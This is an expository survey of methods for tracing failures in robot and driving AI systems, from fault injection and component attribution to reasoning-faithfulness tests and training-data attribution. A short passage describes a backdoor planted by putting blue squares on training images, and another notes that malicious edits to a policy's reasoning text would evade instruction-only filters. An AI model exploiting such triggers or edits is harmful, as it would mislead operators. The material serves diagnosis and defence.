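The investigator can tell a late output from a wrong one by changing its timing and value separately. In the overheated robot, perception's output was correct but late, so delivering it 0.4 seconds earlier prevents the collision. In the other robot, delivering the false report earlier does not help, but correcting it does. A late output can also become a missing one. In the driving tests that *FaultGene* (2026) describes, sensor data that arrive too late for the perception model count as dropped frames.

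**Memory errors.** Computers store numbers as bits, and a hardware fault can flip one from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot stores distances in tenths of a metre, so that 3 metres is 30, or 00011110 in binary. Flipping the leftmost bit gives 158, which places the box 15.8 metres away. Flipping the rightmost bit gives 31, or 3.1 metres, which probably makes no difference.

### Fault injection

Hardware faults may be too rare to study by waiting for them, so engineers insert them on purpose:

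1. Choose the type of fault, its location, when it starts and how long it lasts.
2. Run the system without the fault and record each module's outputs.
3. Restore the same starting state, insert the fault and run the system again.
4. Compare the two runs to see how far the fault spreads: to perception, the planner, the motor commands or the robot's movement.
5. Classify the result as no effect, an error that the system detects, wrong commands without a warning, or a dangerous movement.
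6. Repeat with other locations and times.

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used this method on DriveAV, a self-driving system, inserting 800 random faults into the graphics processor's calculations in each of three driving scenarios. Each test took 5 minutes, so each scenario took 2.7 days. In 1.9% of the 2,400 tests, the fault corrupted the final driving commands without a warning, but it never made the car unsafe.

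This result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even with no dangerous outcomes in 2,400 tests, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 800 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A fault that does no harm on an empty road might cause a crash if it occurred while a pedestrian was crossing, and three scenarios include few such moments. The paper argues for using a Bayesian model, rather than random selection, to choose which faults to inject.

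Processing delays and memory errors are best tested on the robot's own type of computer. FaultGene's set-up, for example, connects driving hardware to a simulated road. It can delay sensor data, shift the sensors' positions and flip bits in the main and graphics processors.

Average results across different faults can be misleading. *Alpha* (2026) injects faults into a simulated robot arm controlled by a language model and traces an overall performance gap entirely to corrupted text from the planner, which failed a format check. An engineer who saw only the average might have tried to improve the arm's sensors or motors. *CREATE* (2026) injects bit flips into a robot's planner and controller separately, so engineers can see which needs more protection.

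### Asking a model to name the cause

It takes less work to show a vision-language model the scene and ask what caused the collision. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers to decide which training videos to generate for an end-to-end driving network. It gives GPT-4o images from a car's six cameras, with the planned path drawn on them, and asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision. GPT-4o answers yes or no for each category and gives a confidence score. If the score exceeds 0.8, *CorrectAD* prompts it again for the specific cause.

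The model's categories matched the experts' labels 91.85% of the time, but the experts had labelled only 27 failures, and the researchers had used the same failures to define the three categories. No whole number of cases out of 27 gives 91.85%, so the figure presumably includes repeated answers about the same cases.

Agreement with experts doesn't establish the cause either, because people who study the same images can make the same mistake. In one published example, the expert's explanation and the model's both list a slippery road and poor visibility as causes. But Ma and colleagues count a collision when the planned path comes too close to another road user or a barrier. This calculation leaves out the tyres' grip, so a slippery road could not have made the car miss its planned path. Poor visibility could still be a cause.

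A newer model might agree with experts more often, but it would still be limited to three categories that leave out hardware and software faults. If an overloaded processor delayed the brake command for a pedestrian, the images would show a pedestrian in front of the car, and the model might well output "foreground".

The labels may still help improve the driving network. In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues tested the failure analysis and the generated videos separately and together. The average collision rate was 0.35% with neither, 0.29% with only the analysis, 0.31% with only the videos and 0.19% with both. But the analysis also selects training scenes that resemble the failures, which might help even if the named cause is wrong. The researchers could check this by giving the video generator deliberately wrong causes and comparing the results.

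To check the label "weather" for a single collision, an investigator would need to rerun the driving network in different weather. Once the simulator reproduces the original rainy collision, they should test clear weather with every vehicle in the same place, rain without the vehicle the car hit, and clear weather without that vehicle.

Suppose the car hit a parked van in the rain. When the scene is rerun, the car collides with something in 90% of runs with both rain and the van, 10% with the van but no rain, and 5% without the van, whether or not it rains. Rain made the collision much more likely, but only because the van was there, so "weather" and "foreground" are each incomplete answers.

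## Tracing contributions inside a single end-to-end network

If the warehouse robot ran on a single network that turned camera images directly into wheel commands, an investigator could still test the camera, the processor and the surroundings, but would have no list of objects to check or correct. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could read how Uber's software had classified the woman at each moment. If the car had used a single driving network, its records would have contained only images, driving commands and the millions of unlabelled numbers in between.

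An investigator can experiment on those numbers directly. Some newer networks also generate a sentence or two of reasoning before they act. The investigator can read and edit this text, although it may have little influence on the action.

### Switching off random parts

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced COAR (component attribution via regression), which estimates how much each part inside a network contributes to one output. In an image classifier, a part might be a convolutional filter, a small grid of weights that responds to a particular pattern. The method has four steps:

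1. Choose one input and a number that summarizes the output. For classifiers, Shah and colleagues used the margin, which is the score for the correct label minus the highest score for a wrong one.
2. Switch off a random 5% or 10% of the parts by setting their weights to zero, run the network and record the margin. Repeat this many thousands of times.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the list of parts that were on.
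4. Test the model's predictions on new random sets of parts.

The linear model is

f(S) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ,

where S is the set of parts that are off, f(S) is the margin without them, b is a constant, and the sum covers every part that is still on. The weight wᵢ is part i's contribution. If it is 0.3, the model predicts that switching off part i lowers the margin by 0.3, regardless of which other parts are off.

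The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual margins on new sets of parts. The last column gives the result of a simpler method, which switches off one part at a time and adds up the effects.

| Network | Parts | Runs per image | COAR | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

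A correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions account for about 42% of the variation in the margin (0.65 squared). The predictions are also less accurate when more parts are turned off than during fitting. For ResNet-50, raising the share of parts turned off from 5% to 10% lowers the correlation from 0.65 to 0.48. Shah and colleagues suggest that a linear model may be too simple to capture how the parts combine.

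The linear assumption fails badly when one part can substitute for another. Suppose either of two parts can detect the box, so the margin is 4 if at least one is on and −2 if both are off. Switching off one part at a time gives each a contribution of zero. COAR does only slightly better if it switches off 5% of the parts, because when one of the two is off, the other is nearly always on. Each gets a weight of about 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, so the model predicts that switching off both would lower the margin by 0.6, when the actual drop is 6.

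The number of runs is also a problem for large networks. If a driving network takes 2 seconds to plan a path, explaining a single moment of driving with 100,000 runs takes more than two days on one processor. Shah and colleagues report that COAR still works well with a fifth to a half as many runs.

They also tested COAR on a planted fault. They put a blue square on half the airplane pictures in a training set, so the resulting network tended to label anything with a blue square as an airplane. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Using COAR, they found 25 parts of the network, about 1% of the total, whose removal raised accuracy on these images to 84% and changed accuracy on normal images by no more than 1%. This is good evidence that COAR can locate a fault inside a network, though not the training images that caused it.

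These experiments used image classifiers and language models, not robots. Setting weights to zero also gives the rest of the network unfamiliar inputs, as a black camera image does. Even with an accurate weight, an investigator learns only that a certain filter matters, not what it detects.

### Probing and steering

An investigator who wants to know whether a network has detected the box can train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. A linear probe calculates

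score = w · h + c,

where h is the list of internal numbers at one point in the network, and w and c are values learned from labelled examples. A high score might mean "box ahead" and a low one "clear aisle".

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The camera image contains the box's colour, so a probe may be able to read the colour from the internal activity even if the colour never affects braking. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of VLA policies, makes the same distinction and notes that showing that information affects the output requires an intervention.

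Steering is such an intervention. The investigator replaces h with

h′ = h + α × w,

where α sets the size of the change, and lets the rest of the network run. If the robot brakes in a clear aisle when the change raises the "box ahead" score, activity in that direction can influence braking. The investigator should also try random changes of the same size, because a large enough disturbance will alter almost any network's output.

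Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used this general approach in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* to change the behaviour of two VLA policies, one in simulation and one on a real arm, without retraining them. *RoboIRS* (2026) uses a linear classifier's weights as the steering direction to make successful runs more likely. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), steering moved a policy's activity toward the pattern of earlier successful runs. The activity stayed close to that pattern in steered runs that succeeded, but shifted only partly or drifted back in those that failed. The paper treats this as evidence that the pattern is linked to success. But a robot that is already succeeding also receives images like those in earlier successes, so its activity would look similar whatever caused the success.

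Researchers can also copy activity from one run into another, a technique called activation patching. It resembles substitution, except that the copied activity need not be correct. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) copied activity from a run with the instruction "Pick up the banana" into one with "Pick up the apple". In three VLA policies, the information that changed the action reached the movement-generating part of the network through a narrow band of middle-to-late layers. An investigator could therefore start with those layers.

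Patching every part separately takes many runs. A faster method estimates all the effects at once by assuming small changes have proportional effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares these estimates with the results of actual patching, because the assumption may not hold for every network.

### When a car detects an obstacle and drives into it

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, applied both kinds of test to Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's driving VLA, which writes a short explanation and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. A linear probe of the network's visual activity gave a scene with an obstacle a higher score than one without it 99.8% of the time. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into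 the obstacle.

The problem persisted in closed-loop simulation. In 24 scenes, a car ahead stopped and Alpamayo had to brake to avoid it. Alpamayo slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with runs in which the other car kept driving, so the stopped car did influence its driving, but Alpamayo still hit it in 13 scenes.

To find out what controlled the planned speed, the researchers removed the network's inputs one at a time. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Earlier driving networks also relied heavily on this record. But the comparison exaggerates that reliance, because an error of 5 metres per second in a planner's estimate of the car's current speed misplaces the car by 32 metres after 6.4 seconds, even if the planner responds perfectly to obstacles.

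A test on 273 recorded driving scenes has a similar weakness. The planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the obstacle. But a good planner might produce similar figures, because most of these obstacles were vehicles parked at the kerb and none required braking. The paired scenes are much better evidence because only the obstacle differs within each pair.

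Cercola and colleagues then checked whether the network could produce a braking path. Alpamayo generates a path by refining random numbers over several steps. At each step, the researchers pushed the path toward stopping short of the obstacle. They used the obstacle's exact position and left the network's weights unchanged. The share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In all the remaining collisions, the obstacle was 8 metres away, which left too little room to stop. In the closed-loop test, collisions fell from 13 to zero.

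This shows that the network can plan to brake, but not how it uses its own information about the obstacle, because the push acted on the path and the researchers supplied the position.

They next replaced the exact position with an estimate from a probe. At six sites that the probe had not been trained on, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. But in a second simulator, an earlier version of the probe could no longer separate scenes with a hazard from those without one. After retraining, it was better at telling vehicles from empty road than at telling stopped vehicles from moving ones. The original 99.8% may therefore mean only that the network had registered an object, not that it had recognized the object was blocking the road, since the paired scenes differed only in whether the object was there.

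### Editing the stated reasoning

A network that writes "stopping for the pedestrian" and then stops may not have stopped for that reason. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the network selects the action. Under the paper's strict definition of faithfulness, the images can affect the action only through the text. A warehouse robot that met this definition would drive on if an investigator changed its text from "box ahead, so brake" to "aisle clear, so continue". If the robot still braked, information about the box must have reached the action by another route.

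Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, carried out this type of test on four driving networks. They let each network write its reasoning, edited the text and had the network plan a path from the edited version. Since a network may react to any change in wording, they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning:

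effect of an edit = shift in the path after the edit − shift after the paraphrase.

The table gives each effect as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. For the third column, a language model rewrote the decision, for example from passing a truck on the left to passing it on the right. For the last column, a fixed template reversed the decision.

| Network and dataset | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision reversed by template |
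|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

Removing the text changed the paths of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision in the text did. For Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision had the larger effect, so its path depends at least partly on the text's content.

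Manalu and colleagues consider even the largest effect of a changed decision weak compared with the effect of blanking the cameras, but blanking the cameras is a drastic change that can produce a meaningless path. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the planned path an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which could matter a great deal near a cyclist.

The researchers also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA's reasoning mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. But many of Alpamayo's statements may concern small sideways movements, such as a nudge around a parked truck. On a road that curves right, a car can nudge left and still end up on the right.

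AutoVLA's text was thus a good guide to its path, even though changing the decision in the text had little effect on the path. The two probably agree because both depend on the same images. An auditor who only checks whether a network's words match its actions would miss how little the words affect the actions.

Asking the network about causes cannot replace such tests. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether a car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, accuracy on these questions had no statistically detectable relation to the accuracy of the paths they planned for the changed scenes.

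### Correcting the reasoning

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found a practical benefit from Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning. They trained a separate model to predict whether a half-written explanation would turn out correct and to steer word choice toward better explanations. The share of correct explanations, as judged by another AI model, rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the number with collisions fell from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%). Across all 888 drives, the collision rate fell from 16.22% to 15.32%, which could be due to chance.

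The 300 drives were those in which the unaltered system had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Some may have been unlucky runs that would have gone better on any second attempt. However, another method that generated four explanations and used the best one left the collision rate on the same drives at 15.33%, so luck alone probably does not explain the improvement.

It is less clear that the car did what the corrected text said. Statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total change in speed after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. If these totals cover every statement, as the paper's description suggests, the average slowdown per statement was only about 0.004 metres per second. Some statements may have come when the car was already stationary, but the figures are still weak evidence that a stated intention to brake leads to braking.

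Cercola and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, yet the planned distance increased by 0.41 metres. The planned distance could not have fallen much, because most of the paths with the car this close already slowed nearly to a stop.

The car plans a new path many times during a drive, so small effects of the text could add up. This might explain why collisions fell even though the text had weak effects on single plans, but none of these studies tested it.

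### A robot arm whose reasoning seems not to matter

DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms, describes the scene and its next step in text before every ten movements. Karnik and colleagues corrected many of the text's errors about whether the arm was holding an object, but the policy's success rate on 1,509 simulated tasks hardly changed (78.9% before and 78.3% after). In a test with 100 tasks, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. None of these differences was statistically significant. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a similar result for the same policy, which succeeded 93.0% of the time with reasoning and 92.7% without.

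In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) got a very different result by replacing object names instead of deleting the text. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They changed the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 simulated episodes for each combination.

| | Correct reasoning | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 97.3% | 76.5% |
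| Wrong instruction | 59.3% | 11.5% |

Correct reasoning added 20.8 percentage points when the instruction was correct and 47.8 when it was wrong. The interaction is −27.0 points because each text can partly make up for an error in the other. These figures are approximate because the wrong names did not always match between conditions and the method of inserting text may have had a small effect itself.

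The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. Trinh and colleagues used LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks in one scene, where only language specifies what the arm should do. In an earlier set of runs, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points on these tasks and by 3.2 to 6.2 points on LIBERO's other three groups. A test with 100 mixed tasks could easily miss effects of that size.

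The type of edit matters too. Deleting the reasoning may do no harm because the arm still has the instruction, but a wrong name in the reasoning gives the arm conflicting information. An investigator who only deletes the reasoning could therefore conclude that it has no influence, even though an error in it might have sent the arm to the wrong object.

### Separate modules, one network or readable reasoning

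Separate modules are useful because an investigator can inspect and correct what passes between them, even if entanglement makes it hard to work out how much each module contributed to a failure. Häon and colleagues, who work on steering vision-language-action (VLA) policies, acknowledge that methods for interpreting these policies fall far short of what classical robotics software offers through its explicit models of movement and control.

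Modular software can also detect a hazard and fail to brake, as Uber's did in Tempe. But the NTSB could identify the rule that delayed braking, and an engineer can calculate what would have happened without it. Cercola and colleagues needed hundreds of simulated scenes to show that an obstacle had too little influence on Alpamayo's path, and they did not find a rule or setting that an engineer could correct.

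Supporters of a single network argue mainly that it is more flexible. Häon and colleagues describe VLA policies as a promising path to robots that adapt quickly to new tasks and environments. Trinh and colleagues point out that training on internet data gives these policies knowledge of objects and language that robot data alone could not supply. A single network can also use details that a list of objects leaves out, such as a stack of boxes starting to lean. These are reasons to expect better performance, but they don't prove it. A fair comparison would train both designs on the same data and test them in the same closed-loop scenes.

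Developers of networks that write out their reasoning hope to combine this flexibility with text that people can check and correct. One such network is the policy Embodied Chain-of-Thought. According to Trinh and colleagues, its success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when its developers had people correct its reasoning.

Whether correcting the reasoning text can change the action depends first on how the developers connected the two. Manalu and colleagues excluded the driving network OmniDrive from their tests because its planner does not receive the text, so editing it could not change the path. ORION's planner receives an internal summary instead of the text. Alpamayo and DeepThinkVLA use the text but also receive the images, which can affect the action independently. An investigator should check these connections before running experiments.

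The connection alone does not guarantee a useful response. Cercola and colleagues tested Senna, a network that outputs a driving decision in words. Its decision was to slow down or stop in 12% of cases with an obstacle and 12% of cases without one, even though its text often described the obstacle, a stopped vehicle.

A designer could close the other route by passing only the readable output to the part that generates movements. Corrections would then affect the movements only through that output, as they do between modules, but the robot would lose any visual detail that the output omitted.

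Some policies already follow their reasoning closely. Trinh and colleagues cite a study of GraspVLA, a policy for robot arms, that paired each instruction with the reasoning for a different task. The arm completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed task. Correcting such a policy's reasoning is likely to work, but so is a malicious edit, and a filter that checks only the user's instruction would not catch that edit.

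## Tracing an output to training data and model versions

With COAR, researchers found 25 parts of an image classifier that made it label pictures with a blue square as airplanes, but the method could not identify the training pictures that caused this behavior. Tracing a fault back to training involves two separate tasks: documenting which data and versions went into the system, and estimating how much a given training example affected a given output. Good documentation can prove that the warehouse robot's training set included a video of a robot pushing a box aside. Documentation alone cannot answer the counterfactual question of whether the robot would have braked if its developers had left that video out.

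### What a usable record contains

An investigator should be able to rebuild the system from its record, or at least recognize each part of it. The record therefore needs:

- hashes of the exact dataset files that went into training
- hashes of the weights before and after training
- the training code and settings, including the random seed and the order of the examples
- the operating settings, such as batch size and number format
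- a log of who changed what, when and why

Names and version numbers are not enough to identify the exact contents of a dataset. If an engineer deletes 200 mislabelled videos from "warehouse-v5" and keeps the name, only the dataset's hash will show the change.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an AI system's parts, such as its models and datasets. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). Two formats for ordinary software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models and datasets. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared their fields for models and found that both cover a model's name, version and licence, but only CycloneDX has a clear counterpart to a full list of file hashes. Neither format covers digital signatures or quantization, which stores a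 model's weights with fewer digits and can change its output.

The SPDX and CycloneDX formats are weaker on training data. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), SPDX has no specific way to record whether a dataset was used for training or testing, and CycloneDX cannot show how datasets relate to one another. The paper proposes an alternative format that links signed records of the data, the training settings and the finished system. A signature helps an investigator check who issued a record and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the record was accurate when it was issued.

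*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) gives a sample record for software that predicts cancer risk. The record includes hashes of the application and the model, the name and version of the training data, the batch size, the number format and the type of processor. An engineer could use these details to set up a faithful replay.

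### Swapping one version at a time

A version log, which EU law will require for safety software in machinery, records when an update happened. An engineer can find out what the update did by restoring the old version of one component, changing nothing else and rerunning the same tests.

Suppose a company installs a new perception model and a new planner in its warehouse robots on the same night, and collisions increase. An engineer runs all four combinations of the old and new versions through the same 1,000 simulated trips.

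| Perception model | Planner | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2% |
| New | Old | 1% |
| Old | New | 2% |
| New | New | 11% |

The new perception model performs slightly better than the old one when it runs with the old planner. But restoring either old version solves the problem, so an engineer who tried only the old perception model would wrongly blame the new one alone. The interaction is 10 percentage points, which is the joint change of +9 minus the separate changes of −1 and 0.

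According to the logs, the old model typically gave boxes a confidence score of 0.9, and the new one gives them 0.6. The old planner ignored objects that scored below 0.4, but the new one ignores those below 0.7. Either update works on its own, but together they make the robot ignore boxes. The company can keep both updates if it lowers the planner's threshold.

A new model version may combine several changes, such as extra training data and a different learning rate. To separate their effects, the engineer has to train one model with the new data and the old learning rate, and another with the old data and the new learning rate. Training is partly random, so each combination needs several training runs.

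If the company has instead installed 16 updates one after another, the engineer can test the version halfway through, then keep halving the remaining range. Four tests are enough to find the update that introduced the fault, provided the fault persisted in every later version and the tests detect it reliably.

### Retraining without an example

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to train the model again without it:

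effect of z = f(model trained on all data) − f(model trained on all data except z).

Here z is the example and f is any number measured on the finished model, such as its success rate or the probability of a certain action.

Testing an example's influence by retraining the model without it takes a lot of computation, partly because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training data of GPT2-small, a small language model from 2019. To average out the randomness, it used 50 random seeds. For each seed, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes this kind of test as "not broken, just noisy", because one example's effect is usually small compared with the variation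 between runs.

An investigator usually wants to explain one installed model rather than the average of many retrained ones. So *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) proposes fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only removing examples can change the result. A usable record therefore includes the seed and the order of the examples.

Removing one example at a time can also miss a cause. If the robot learned to push boxes aside from ten similar videos, deleting any one of them may change nothing, so the investigator should also remove all ten together.

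### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates how f would change if training gave an example slightly more weight:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The model's weights are θ, and ℓ(z, θ) is its training error on example z. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights move away from their trained values. If it curves sharply, the other examples keep the weights from moving far, so z has less influence. Removing z from the n training examples changes f by roughly −1/n times z's influence.

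Suppose a model with a single weight predicts a robot's stopping distance as the average of ten measured stops. The average is 1 metre, but one stop, on a wet floor, took 2.5 metres. If the training error is half the squared difference, its gradient for the wet stop is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. H and ∇f both equal 1, so the influence is 1.5. Removing the wet stop should therefore lower the prediction by a tenth of that, 0.15, to 0.85 metres. Averaging the other nine stops gives 0.83 metres, which is close to the estimate.

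The method is much less reliable for large neural networks. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it, and a small change in the data can change the course of training. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid approximating H by working backward through every step of training to calculate how each example affected the final output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that this calculation takes about as much compute as one training run. The result can be used to predict the effect of removing any set of examples, but only on one output.

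A datamodel takes a different approach. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, measure f for each one, and fit a linear model:

predicted f(S) = Σ τ(z),

where S is the subset, the sum covers every example in it, and τ(z) is the estimated contribution of example z. COAR fits the same kind of model to a network's internal parts, and datamodels share its weakness: they can underestimate examples that can stand in for one another.

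To check these methods, researchers remove random sets of examples, retrain the model, and compare the predicted results with the actual ones. The usual score is the rank correlation between the two. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the data and obtained a correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned a language model with two billion parameters on instructions and obtained a correlation of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

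These results are impressive, but an investigator may want to remove every example of a certain behaviour, which could change the model far more than removing a random 1%. The method also requires the original training procedure, sometimes changed slightly so that its results vary smoothly with the data.

### Which demonstrations taught a robot to fail

Many robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration affects closed-loop success:

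1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the task several times, and score each success +1 and each failure −1.
3. Use influence functions to estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered the probability of the actions in each attempt.
4. Average these influences over the steps of an attempt, multiply by its score, and average the results over all attempts.

If a demonstration has an average influence of 4 on the actions in a successful attempt and 6 on those in a failed one, its score is (4 − 6) / 2 = −1, so removing it should help. The method doesn't need a model of the robot's surroundings, because the attempts already show where the actions led.

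The researchers tested CUPID on a real arm, using tasks where they knew why the robot would fail. In one task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest lifted it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. A policy retrained on demonstrations chosen by CUPID lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

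In another task, the arm had to take a book from a shelf. The researchers had built the training data so that most horizontal pulls had a white background. The test scene also had a white background, so the arm often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book lay on top. CUPID identified this link by giving low scores to demonstrations that combined a horizontal pull with a white background. Removing low-scoring demonstrations raised success from 44% to 84%, though these percentages are approximate because each policy had 25 attempts.

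Removing data does not always help. On a simulated task called Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while on a simpler lifting task, 15% of the data was enough.

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) selects useful data from large collections of demonstrations for other tasks and robots. It uses datamodels or the exact influence calculation, and measures the policy's error on a few held-out demonstrations of the new task instead of its success rate. On one simulated task, a policy trained on the selected tenth of the data succeeded seven times as often as one trained on everything. The full collection included many poor movements and other tasks, so selection had a lot of room to improve the result.

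DataMIL scores the data without robot trials, but its measure is an open-loop test, which can hide large effects. Dass and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is noisy, though on their simulated task, selecting data with it worked almost as well as using actual success rates. The calculations took several times as much computation as training a policy on all the data.

Newer methods need less computation or choose better combinations of demonstrations. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the influence calculation for a VLA policy with billions of parameters from about 8,055 graphics-processor hours to 26. On six real tasks, the policy succeeded in 60% of trials when trained on all the demonstrations, 68% with the two-thirds that ATHENA chose and 50% with a random two-thirds. With 150 trials per policy, the gain over the full data could be due to chance, but the gain over the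 random selection is less likely to be.

CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so it may choose many that teach the same thing. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this redundancy by also favouring demonstrations that affect different attempts from the ones affected by demonstrations already chosen. The researchers combined 10 real demonstrations with 600 of 1,200 simulated ones and tested the resulting policies on real robots, with 40 trials per task.

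| Simulated demonstrations | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| 600 at random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| 600 chosen by DataMIL | 22.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| 600 chosen by CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

The choice of demonstrations clearly mattered, since a random 600 did no better on average than the full set. TUCO's lead over CUPID is less certain. It averaged only 2.1 percentage points for policies trained on demonstrations from two simulators and tested in one of them.

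Some methods look for bad demonstrations directly. *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each training step would change the policy in the same direction as clean demonstrations of similar situations. Removing the demonstrations that failed this check raised success on real robots from 35.0% to 67.5%. However, *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026), which trained ten policies per condition, concludes that the ability to detect bad demonstrations is at best a rough guide to whether removing them will improve the policy. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) warns that if bad demonstrations are longer than good ones, a method may appear to detect quality when it only detects length.

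If a policy improves after retraining without some demonstrations, those demonstrations were harmful as a group, but the improvement doesn't show which of them caused a particular failure. To investigate one collision, an engineer should set f to the probability of the action that led to it and find the demonstrations with the most influence on that action. The engineer should then retrain twice, once without those demonstrations and once without a random group of the same size. If only the first removal makes the action much less likely, and this holds across several seeds, this is good evidence that those demonstrations contributed.

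### Text that matches and text that caused

One way to look for the source of a language model's output is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. The search is fast because the index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest exact matches, keeps the most unusual ones and displays up to ten documents for each.

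In one example, OLMo generated the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words in OLMo's training data. A user can open the matching documents and check their sources. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. If thousands of pages mention the Space Needle's origin, deleting the ten that the tool displays would probably not change the answer.

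A document can also influence an output without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the code's true source first. Each new name interrupts the exact match, leaving short fragments that also appear in many other programs.

Influence methods are meant to find the training documents that caused an output, but they can do worse than a word search. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught it each answer. With one document per fact, the influence method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10% of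 them. When the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, it found almost none. BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout because the invented functions had distinctive names.

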